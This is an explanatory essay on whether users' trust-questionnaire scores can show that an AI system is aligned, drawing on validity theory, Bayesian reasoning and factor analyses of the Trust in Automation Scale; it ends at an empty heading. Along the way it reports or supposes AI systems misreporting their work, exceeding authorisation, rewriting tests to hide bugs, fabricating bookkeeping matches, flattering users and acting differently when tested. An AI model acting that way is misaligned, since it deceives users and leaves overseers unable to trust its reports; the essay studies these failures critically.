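# Self-reported trust scales as evidence that an AI system is aligned

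## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and alignment

Self-reported trust scales are questionnaires on which people rate how far they trust a machine. Researchers wrote the most widely used one for automation more than twenty years ago, and researchers and companies now give such scales to the users of AI systems. In a typical case, a company might update its AI assistant, find that users' mean trust rating has risen from 4.8 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale, and cite the rise as a sign that the update made the assistant better aligned. The rise may well be real, but it is less clear what has risen, since people use the word "trust" for an opinion about a machine, an attitude towards it and a way of behaving with it, and "aligned" means something narrower than "good".

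### Alignment and competence

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Competence is how well the system carries out whatever it pursues. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and it rewrites the test so that the bug no longer shows. That may take skill, but it isn't what the programmer intended. The definition of alignment includes unchecked behavior because the programmer probably sees only a passing test. A translation assistant can be aligned but lack competence. It translates a contract as faithfully as it can and marks the passages it is unsure of, but still gets a third of the legal terms wrong.

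Greater competence did not bring good alignment in GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model whose planned release OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped in 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, it pushed ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on describing its own work. Users might well have rated it above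 its predecessor, at least at first, because finished work is easier to notice than an action missing from the summary.

Behavioural tests produced the evidence that stopped the release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations (fixed tests for known risks), monitoring of the model during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for conditions that make the model misbehave. Developers also learn from incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months.

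OpenAI's list of methods does not include surveys of users' trust, but the methods it does include have gaps. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which the company calls eval-awareness. Trust ratings would be useful if they could supply further evidence, because questionnaires are inexpensive and users encounter the system in situations that no tester anticipated.

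### Two models of trust

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). In that model, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, on the expectation that the party will act in a particular way. It rests on a judgement of the party's ability (skill at the task in hand), benevolence (wishing the truster well) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts).

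Lee and See applied the idea to machines in 2004, defining trust as a person's attitude that a machine or other agent will help them reach their goals when they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call this the most common definition in the literature on trust between humans and AI. Uncertainty and vulnerability are important to the definition because someone who can check every output without effort or expense, or who loses nothing when an output is wrong, has no need to trust the system. Lee and See's grounds for trust are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers developed it).

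Ability and performance are about competence, while benevolence and integrity bear on alignment. The faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, such as misreporting its own actions, are lapses of integrity in the everyday sense. Process bears on both competence and alignment, because knowing how a system works could help a user judge how often it will err and what it is trying to do.

Lee and See framed purpose, the component of trust that looks closest to alignment, as a matter of what the maker intended. The difference between the maker's intentions and the system's goals hardly matters for a thermostat, which does not pursue some other goal when it fails, but a trained language model can pursue a goal its maker did not intend. OpenAI presumably did not intend its model to misreport its work, so a user who judged the company's intentions correctly would have learned little about the model. Some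 questionnaires have purpose items that are even less relevant to alignment. Everett and colleagues cite one that includes "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task", and they remark that a system can fit that description even when its designers had unethical aims.

Everett and colleagues favour a simpler division between performance trust and moral trust, where moral trust means expecting a system to be ethical and sincere. They note that a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. How much each kind of trust contributes to an overall rating seems to depend on the product. In one preprint they cite, covering 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A rise in trust in a navigation app therefore probably reflects a rise in its perceived competence.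 It is harder to guess which kind of trust has risen for a general assistant, which gives both directions and personal advice.

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on machines, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a trustee that can be moved by good will or answer to a commitment, and a machine can do neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as things to trust whether or not the philosophers are right. In another preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This is enough reason to give people trust questionnaires, since they record an attitude people do have, but it leaves open whether that attitude is appropriate towards an AI system.

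### From trustworthiness to reliance

A bookkeeper asks the company's AI assistant to match 100 invoices to bank payments and list any it cannot match. The assistant's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it: competence, integrity and good purpose. In this task, competence is how many invoices it matches correctly, integrity is whether it admits its failures, and good purpose is whether it aims for correct books or for books that look finished. These properties do not depend on what anyone thinks of the assistant.

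Perceived trustworthiness is the bookkeeper's estimate of those facts. She bases it on the tidy summary, the confident wording and the four or five matches she happened to check, and she may be wrong. Trust is the attitude that follows from this estimate. She expects the assistant to help her get the books right, knowing that she cannot check everything and will have to explain any errors. The estimate and the attitude usually go together, but some people trust more readily than others on the same evidence. Reliance is what she does, in this case filing the matches without opening the invoices.

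Suppose the old version matched 92 invoices correctly and listed the other eight as unmatched. The new version gets the same 92 right, but it pairs the remaining eight with whatever payment is nearest in amount and lists no failures. This makes it less trustworthy. But its summary looks cleaner, so her estimate rises and her trust rises with it, and on the next survey she moves her rating from 5 to 6. Her reliance may not change, since she was already filing the matches without reading them as the quarter closed. The higher rating accurately reflects her increased trust, even though the assistant's trustworthiness has fallen.

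An update that made the assistant more honest could also raise her trust, if she noticed. But Everett and colleagues stress that people judge trustworthiness from limited cues, which may not reflect how trustworthy a system is. Their example of a mismatch is interpretability, meaning designs that let people see how a system reaches its outputs. These designs should make a system easier to judge, but the evidence on whether they raise trust is mixed.

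Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's actual trustworthiness. A person relies appropriately by following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two ways to fail at this: over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. With the new version, the bookkeeper accepts 100 matches, 92 of them correct. Her eight wrong acceptances are all over-reliance, and the 92 correct ones are no evidence that she can tell a good match from a bad one. Raees and Papangelis likewise point out that a user who accepts everything an accurate system suggests will do well on average without relying appropriately.

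Because trust should be calibrated to trustworthiness, a rise from 4.8 to 5.2 in the company's survey is welcome only if the assistant became more trustworthy or users had trusted it too little before. Otherwise it is a problem. Scharowski and colleagues add that distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted and even desirable. By the same reasoning, an update that taught the assistant to admit its failures could lower its trust ratings while improving its alignment.

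### What a questionnaire score is

Researchers can't observe trust directly because it is an attitude, so they mostly ask people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. A questionnaire scale is a set of statements or questions, called items, intended to measure a single attribute or a few related ones. Respondents rate how much they agree with each item, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score.

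The most frequently used scale is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its items include "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive". Seven items are favourable to the system and five are unfavourable. To get one trust score, researchers reverse the unfavourable answers, so that a 2 on a 7-point scale becomes a 6, and then average all twelve. Answers of 6, 5 and 2 to the three items above would average (6 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 5.7. Other researchers report separate scores for trust and distrust. Validation studies have examined this choice at length.

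Of the three sample items, the first concerns competence, while the ones on integrity and deception bear on alignment. Citing a TIAS score as evidence of alignment therefore has some basis, but the average doesn't show which answers changed. If every user raised five of the twelve answers by one point and left the other seven alone, the mean would rise by 5/12, or about 0.4, which is the company's entire rise from 4.8 to 5.2. Those five could include both the integrity and deception items or neither of them. The company would have to look at the answers item by item to find out.

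The TIAS also mixes trustworthiness and trust, two of the concepts distinguished in the bookkeeper's case. Its item "The system is reliable" expresses an estimate of trustworthiness, while "I am confident in the system" is closer to trust itself. Everett and colleagues find the same mixture in many trust scales and doubt that a clean separation is possible, or even desirable.

Researchers judge a scale by several standards, and a good result on one does not carry over to the next. Internal consistency is how strongly the items agree with one another. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, or as omega, a related figure that does not assume that every item reflects the attribute equally well. For k items whose answers have an average correlation r̄ with one another, the standardised form of alpha is

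$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Everett and colleagues list an alpha of 0.97 for the S-TIAS, a three-item short form of the TIAS. A three-item scale needs an average correlation of about 0.92 between items to reach that alpha, so people who agree with one item nearly always agree with the others. A longer scale can have a high alpha with weaker correlations. Twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.5 give an alpha of 0.92. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated, whatever the cause, so three questions about how pleasant the assistant's tone is could also reach 0.97.

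Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is claimed to measure. Researchers gather evidence for it over time by checking whether the items group together as the theory predicts, and whether scores agree with other measures of the same attribute and differ from measures of other attributes. If a trust score depended mainly on how long people had used the product, its construct validity would be poor, even if its alpha were high.

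Criterion validity is how closely a questionnaire's scores correlate with an external standard. The standard may be behaviour, such as whether people take the system's advice, or a known difference between systems. To test against a known difference, researchers show people a system that works well and one that works badly, and check whether the ratings differ.

The company's score of 5.2 could measure its users' trust very well and still be a poor measure of alignment. If researchers have tested the scale only on systems with different error rates, they have shown that its scores respond to competence. To use the scale as evidence of alignment, as the company did, someone would need to test it on systems that make equally few errors but pursue different goals.

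## The inference from a trust score to alignment

A company that takes a rise in its trust score from 4.8 to 5.2 as a sign of better alignment is reasoning backwards along a chain of causes. In that chain, the update changed how the assistant behaves, and users saw some sign of the change, thought better of the assistant, trusted it more, and gave it higher ratings. The rise is evidence about the change in behavior only if each step responds mainly to the one before it.

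### From the system to the score

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this chain in its trustworthiness assessment model, which is adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. Nobody can see extraversion directly, so an observer infers it from cues, such as talkativeness or a colourful wardrobe, and sometimes gets it wrong. Users can't see a system's actual trustworthiness either, so they estimate it from outputs, response times, a reported accuracy figure or a company logo. This estimate is the perceived trustworthiness. Users are willing to trust the system if the estimate passes a personal threshold, which is lower for people who trust readily.

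Schlicker and colleagues propose that a user's estimate of a system's trustworthiness is accurate only under four conditions. The cues must be relevant, meaning that they correlate with actual trustworthiness, and available to the user. The user must detect them and weight them correctly. A human-like manner tends to raise trust, but it is not a relevant cue because a developer can give it to any system, however capable. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call such features "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues". The quality of the training data is relevant but often unavailable, and a user may never detect a document behind an inconspicuous link. Schlicker and colleagues also cite studies in which lay people gave more weight to a few experiences of their own than to the results of large-scale testing.

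Availability is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet for alignment, because users get few cues about behaviour that nobody checks. The programmer whose assistant rewrote a test to hide a bug could notice everything on the screen, weigh it perfectly and still rate that assistant as highly as one that had fixed the bug. Schlicker and colleagues would call this assessment justified, because the programmer used the available cues properly, but inaccurate. The developer would have to show users more, for instance by listing every file the assistant changed, because teaching them to look harder would not help much.

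In the model's terms, a colleague's recommendation, a certification label and a chief executive's speech are secondary cues, which reflect somebody else's assessment. That assessment may be mistaken or deliberately false, as the data were in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. If a company announces that its new version is its best-aligned so far and then surveys its users, part of any rise in trust scores may come from the announcement, and the company would be counting its own claim as evidence of alignment.

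Schlicker and colleagues also treat actual trustworthiness as relative to the standards of the person who trusts. A novice who wants better results than their own might reasonably find a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy trustworthy, while an expert might require 95%. Trustworthiness can also differ between two people with the same standard, for example if the software recognises melanoma in 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A mean rating averages over these people. It can also rise because users have lowered their standards, which on this definition makes the system more trustworthy to them even though its goals have not changed.

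The last step, from trust to stated trust, depends on the questionnaire. The TIAS includes the item "I am familiar with the system". Schlicker and colleagues classify this item as measuring neither trust nor trustworthiness, since a person can trust a system they have never used. If users' answers to this item rose by three points over their first months with a product, the 12-item average would rise by 0.25, more than half of the company's 0.4.

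### Valid for trust, invalid for alignment

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Trust fits this definition because it is an attribute of the people who answer the questionnaire, but alignment is an attribute of the system they are answering about. A company that cites trust scores as evidence of alignment is using its users as measuring instruments, much as a researcher might use psychiatrists to rate patients. It needs evidence that users' trust depends on whether the system is aligned.

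Cronbach and Meehl illustrate such evidence with a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further findings could support the anxiety interpretation, for example if fellow students rated high scorers as tense, or if scores were unrelated to career aims, which would count against the ambition explanation.

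A company that uses trust ratings to predict which customers will renew a subscription only needs to check whether the ratings correlate with renewals. Using the ratings to measure alignment requires results that rival explanations do not predict, such as higher ratings for a version of the AI system that is more honest but less agreeable.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to estimate the share of variation in a score that is irrelevant to the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose that, across 50 assistants, mean trust scores correlated 0.70 with an independent measure of agreeableness. If agreeableness and alignment are unrelated, at least 49% of the reliable variation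 in the assistants' mean trust scores would be irrelevant to alignment.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways a score can misrepresent a construct. The measure may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and respond to other things as well. A trust score has both faults as a measure of alignment, because it leaves out behaviour that users never see and responds to tone, brand and familiarity.

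Messick also holds that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and not to the test itself, so the same twelve questions can be valid for measuring trust but not alignment. Similarly, a bathroom scale measures weight accurately, and its readings carry some information about height because tall people weigh more on average, but a gain of five kilos is not evidence that an adult has grown taller.

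Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this idea into a procedure. The people who propose an interpretation write it out as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion, and then ask how plausible each one is. The company's argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The answers reflect how far the surveyed users trust the assistant.
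2. The surveyed users resemble the rest.
3. Users trust the assistant more because it has become more trustworthy.
4. It has become more trustworthy through better alignment and not only through greater competence.

Ordinary validation of a questionnaire supports the first step, and good sampling supports the second, but neither is evidence for the third or fourth. On Kane's approach, the fourth step needs more support than the first because it is a much more ambitious claim.

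Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, disagree with much of this tradition. They define validity as a simple property of a test, which is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the scores and the attribute is therefore not enough to make a test valid. If the companies with the best-aligned models also happened to employ the best interface designers, trust would correlate with alignment across companies, yet a badly aligned model behind the same attractive interface would score just as well.

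The causal condition is easy to accept for trust, since people's attitudes presumably influence what they tick. Differences in alignment, however, can affect the ratings only if users can see them, and even then better alignment may lower the ratings, as when an assistant learns to admit its failures. So even where alignment affects the ratings, a company can't infer from a rise in ratings that alignment has improved unless it knows the direction of the effect.

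Some AI researchers have begun to apply the same theory to the evaluation of AI systems. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should define the concept they want to measure before they choose an instrument for it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines what evaluators can justifiably claim from a given result, including whether a model's exam scores show that it can reason in general. The step from trust ratings to alignment seems longer, because the model produces the exam answers but not the trust ratings.

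### How much a rise should change the estimate

Validity theory gives a list of things that could go wrong. To find out how much evidence remains, one can compare how probable a rise would be under rival explanations. Call the rise R, the hypothesis that the update improved alignment A, and the hypothesis that it only made the assistant more agreeable G. If these are the only two possibilities, then

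$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(G \mid R)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It favours A when it is above 1 and G when it is below 1, and it barely changes the estimate when it is near 1.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that before the survey the two hypotheses are equally probable, at 0.5 each. If alignment improved, ratings would rise with probability 0.7, and if the assistant only became more agreeable they would rise with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875, and the probability that alignment improved after a rise is

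$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.47$$

The rise in ratings has lowered the probability slightly. Had the ratings not risen, the ratio would have been 0.3 / 0.2, and the probability would have gone up to 0.6. This follows from the assumption that flattery raises ratings more dependably than good conduct does. That assumption is a guess, although Raees and Papangelis point out that a person might highly trust a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice.

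A better study could lower the second figure. For example, researchers might rewrite both versions' answers in the same neutral tone and use only tasks on which the users have expressed no opinion. An assistant that had merely become more agreeable would have little opportunity to show it. If the probability of a rise under G fell to 0.2, the likelihood ratio would be 3.5 and the probability of better alignment would reach 0.78.

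That calculation keeps P(R | A) at 0.7, which may be too high, because the rewriting could also remove some of the wording a more honest assistant uses to express its doubts. If P(R | A) fell to 0.4, the ratio would be 2 and the result 0.67. This is still much higher than 0.47, and the whole gain comes from the design of the study.

### What a larger survey adds

A company might hope to settle the matter with numbers. Suppose that 2,000 users rate each version and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the difference between the two means, which is the typical size of the error from having surveyed these users and not others, is

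$$1.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.038$$

A rise of 0.4 points is more than ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the calculation in the previous section already assumed the rise was real, so the likelihood ratio is still 0.875 and the probability that alignment improved is still 0.47.

To see why, split the observed rise into three parts:

$$\text{observed rise} = a + b + e$$

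Here *a* is the effect of better alignment on ratings, *b* is the effect of everything else that pushes most users in the same direction, such as a warmer tone, and *e* is noise from the choice of users and their moods on the day. Averaging over more people shrinks *e* because individual differences cancel out, but it doesn't shrink *b*, which is present in nearly everyone's answer. With 20,000 users per version, the company would know the sum of *a* and *b* to within a few hundredths of a point, but would know no more about how much of it came from alignment. Messick calls variation like *b* "excess reliable variance".

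Large samples are still useful because they rule out luck, a real possibility with 50 users, and let a company compare groups. If ratings rose mainly among people who routinely check the assistant's work, and hardly at all among people who never do, agreeableness would be a less convincing explanation. The comparison would again be what improves the evidence, and the large sample would make it possible.

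### Training on approval

So far this analysis has assumed that the two hypotheses start out equally probable. That assumption may favor the alignment hypothesis too much, because of how developers train assistants. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more frequent. This selects for approval, which depends partly on the same surface features that raise trust.

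Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A simple model shows how this happens. Let the rating of an answer, *r*, be the sum of its real quality, *q*, and its surface appeal, *s*, with all three measured from their averages. If *q* and *s* are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with a given rating is

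$$E(q \mid r) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2}\; r$$

where σ² is the variance of each part. When quality and appeal vary equally, an answer rated 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. Now suppose that training has already made the easy improvements, so that the remaining answers differ little in quality and a lot in appeal, with four times as much variance in appeal. An answer rated 2 points above average is then only 0.4 points better. The harder developers select on approval, the more of each further gain may be appeal.

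Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching pupils for mental tests. A higher score reflects a real gain if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training can distort scores on a trust questionnaire in the same way, even when no developer has trained on its items, because training on thumbs-up ratings teaches the model to do whatever pleases users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, and experiments have directly tested how sycophancy affects ratings.

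Training on approval mostly changes the starting odds in the calculation. If developers have trained an update heavily on users' preferences, one might put the probability that it only became more agreeable at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The probability of better alignment would then be 0.27 after the original survey. The study that kept agreeableness out would still raise that probability from its starting value of 0.3 to 0.6, so careful design can partly offset the effect of such training.

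Training on preferences also teaches models to follow instructions and answer the question asked, which is part of what users intend, so it can improve both alignment and ratings. But the ratings don't show how much of their increase came from better alignment.

### What users may notice first

There is still a good argument for taking trust ratings seriously, because users together encounter a very large number of situations. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand test conversations, but it will occur about a hundred times a day in an assistant that holds a million conversations daily. Users also have real work at stake and are not running tests, so their conversations can expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

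Behavioural tests should not be treated as the final standard either. Cronbach and Meehl note that the criterion in a validation study is sometimes no more valid than the test, and that a measure can become more trusted than its original criterion. Their example is the thermometer. People first accepted mercury columns because the readings agreed roughly with what felt hot or cold. Later they trusted the thermometer over their own skin because it gave steadier readings and fitted a theory of heat. So if users lose trust in a model that has passed its alignment tests, the tests may be wrong. But people had good reason to rely on the thermometer because it produced regular results, such as melting points that hardly varied between samples of the same material. Trust scores would need a comparably regular relationship with alignment before they could count against the results of behavioural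 tests.

The argument is stronger for falls in trust than for rises. Developers try to make products that people like, and often train for it, so a fall happens despite their efforts. Suppose, again for illustration, that an update has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, and that a fall in trust is four times as likely with such a fault as without it. A fall would then raise the chance of a fault to about 31%. That is enough to justify reading some transcripts, though it doesn't prove there is a fault, since a more honest assistant might also lose trust.

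However, a mean rating can hide rare faults. In the survey of 2,000 users per version, the mean has to fall by about 0.08 points, or two standard errors, to stand out from noise. If a fault takes 2 points off the rating of each user who meets it, about 4% of users have to meet it to cause that fall. The fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably go unnoticed in the average, and the company would do better to look for it in complaints and written comments. All of these methods rely on users noticing that something went wrong, which they are well placed to do when an assistant deletes their files but not when it quietly misstates what it did.

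### Warranted trust

In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues introduced a distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust in AI that is also based on calibration. According to the summary in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), calibrated trust is warranted and any other trust is unwarranted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued similarly about people and institutions that we should aim to place trust well, and that more trust is no improvement if it goes to the untrustworthy. Everett and colleagues likewise think it is more important for AI to be trustworthy than trusted. They cite research that found harmful over-trust in risky financial decisions and in distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians.

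To find out whether users' trust in its assistant is warranted, a company needs a measure of the assistant's trustworthiness that does not come from those users' impressions. With such a measure, trust ratings become informative, because a gap between the two shows that users expect too much or too little of the assistant. Without one, the company cannot tell whether a rise in the trust rating from 4.8 to 5.2 is an improvement or means that more of the trust is misplaced.

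The philosophers who hold that people can rely on AI but not trust it would deny that the survey measures trust in the first place. Everett and colleagues quote one who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" and another who writes that "people trust people, not technology". On this view, a user who reports trusting an assistant must be expressing something else, perhaps an expectation that it will work or confidence in the people who built it.

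If these philosophers are right, some questionnaire items, such as "The system has integrity", fail the first half of Borsboom and colleagues' definition because the attribute they are meant to measure doesn't exist. The objection applies less to alignment as defined here, which concerns what a system pursues. One can ask whether a coding assistant fixes bugs or hides them without assuming it has good will towards anyone.

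The objection does affect how to interpret a rise in trust scores. Confidence that the assistant will work is mainly a judgement of competence. Confidence in its makers may rise after a popular announcement or fall after a scandal, without any change to the model. Everett and colleagues also report a worry that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility from developers to their systems. A company could distinguish confidence in the assistant from confidence in its makers by asking users about each separately.

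## Questionnaire validation studies

Validation studies test the first step of the company's argument, that the answers reflect how far users trust the assistant. They also show which opinions make up a trust score, and therefore how much the score depends on users' views of a system's honesty and intentions.

### How the TIAS was built

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report for the US Air Force, describes the work behind the TIAS. It appeared two years before the journal article that most researchers cite. Earlier questionnaires had followed each researcher's own theory of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They ran three studies, and participants in all three rated words rather than machines.

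Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which of 138 words were related to trust, and wrote descriptions of trust that supplied more words. The researchers dropped words that most of the students thought irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, which left 96. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, some thinking of trust between people, some of trust in automated systems, and some of trust in general. The researchers kept 30 of the most strongly related words, which make 435 possible pairs. Thirty more people, ten for each kind of trust, rated how similar the two words in each pair were.

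A cluster analysis sorted the words by similarity into twelve groups, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group. Seven words, including "deception", "lie" and "betray", became "The system is deceptive". "Honesty" was in a group with "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love", and all six became "The system is reliable". Most people would probably read that statement as being about errors and breakdowns, so the favourable half of the questionnaire covers honesty only as a part of "integrity".

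HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation*, an expert review from a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, notes that the twelve groups seem to match the diagram for trust between people, not the one for trust in machines. This may be just a printing error, because the text of the 1998 report describes the groups as if the captions of the two diagrams had been swapped.

Jian and colleagues left validation to later work. They suggested making an automated system gradually worse and checking that people both rely on it less and rate it lower. The reviewers at the HRI Scale Database gave the scale 6 of 13 points on their guidelines for scale development. They found no definition of trust, no figure for internal consistency and no test of validity, and they could not tell whether anyone had tried out the finished statements before publication.

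### What the twelve items are about

The items can be sorted by subject as follows.

| Subject | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and deception | is deceptive; behaves in an underhanded manner; I am suspicious of its intent, action or output; has integrity | 4 |
| Harm | its action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 1 |
| Dependability | provides security; is dependable; is reliable | 3 |
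| General attitude | I am wary of it; I am confident in it; I can trust it | 3 |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with it | 1 |

Four of the TIAS's items, a third of the scale, bear on intent. That is more than one might expect from a questionnaire designed for industrial automation, and it counts in its favour as evidence about alignment. One of the four is ambiguous, though, because someone who thinks an assistant is well-meaning but careless could still be suspicious of its "output".

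Three of the four intent items are also unfavourable to the system, so researchers who score the seven favourable items separately, as a measure of trust, keep only one intent item, the one on integrity. The S-TIAS has no intent items. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cut the scale to three items, on confidence, reliability and general trust, because twelve questions interrupt people too much when a study needs repeated measurements. Users who began to suspect an assistant of deceiving them would presumably lower those ratings, but researchers couldn't tell from the answers that suspected deception was the reason.

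The familiarity item can raise the score without any change in trust, and it has more weight when researchers use only the seven favourable items. If a user's rating of "I am familiar with the system" rises from 2 to 6 as they get used to a product, the mean of all twelve items rises by 4/12, or 0.33. The seven-item trust score rises by 4/7, or 0.57, which is more than the rise from 4.8 to 5.2 that the company took as a sign of better alignment.

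Some students in the first study judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. The larger group of raters then put it among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems. Later data nonetheless support leaving it out. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 questionnaires completed by 91 people who had worked with an autonomous agent in US Army simulations. A factor shared by the items explained 73% to 89% of the variation in answers to each of the other six favourable items, but only 48% for familiarity. They suggested rewording the item or removing it.

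### Trust and distrust as separate scores

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so a single score is enough. Their evidence was that words' average ratings for closeness to trust and to distrust correlated at about −0.95. This shows that words close in meaning to distrust, such as "betray", are far in meaning from trust, but not that a person who trusts a system a great deal must distrust it very little.

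In an example from Scharowski and colleagues, someone might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. Suppose this person's answers average 6 on the seven trust items and 5 on the five distrust items. After reversing the distrust answers, so that 5 becomes 3, the single score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 12, or 4.75. A newcomer with no strong opinion, who averages 4 on trust and 2.2 on distrust, also gets 4.75. A company that looked only at the single score could not tell this newcomer from the user who had found a serious fault.

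To find out whether a set of items measures one attribute or several, researchers use factor analysis. It treats the answers as effects of a few unobserved variables, called factors, plus noise. The strength of an item's link to a factor is its loading, λ. If two items *i* and *j* depend on the same factor, the model predicts that their correlation will be

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. If they depend on different factors, and the factors correlate at φ, the prediction is

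$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j \varphi$$

Researchers then compare the predictions with the correlations they find. They either specify beforehand which items belong together (confirmatory factor analysis) or infer the groupings from the data (exploratory factor analysis).

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss tested the TIAS in 2008. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students used an automated aid in a monitoring task and filled in the questionnaire after each of three trials. A model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers best. Perrig and colleagues found the same two factors in 2023 with an AI system that estimated property values, but that system always behaved in a trustworthy way.

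Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,500 people in the United States and analysing the answers of 1,485. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and one of the two systems was faulty. The faulty chatbot said, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the faulty car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in the TIAS, with "the AI" in place of "the system". The table compares the two models on three common measures of fit. RMSEA and SRMR measure how far a model is from the data, so lower is better. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, so higher is better.

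| Measure of fit | Usual standard | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model meets none of the three standards, while the two-factor model meets two and misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin. The two-factor model therefore describes the answers better, though not completely. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never to average all twelve items.

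The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. That figure combines ratings of good and bad systems, and the contrast between them makes trust and distrust look more like opposites than they would for any one system. A rough correction using the published means and standard deviations gives a correlation of about −0.46 among ratings of the same video. A company that surveys the users of a single assistant should likewise expect the weaker correlation, which means that many users' trust scores would not reliably predict their distrust.

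### Why a high alpha settles little

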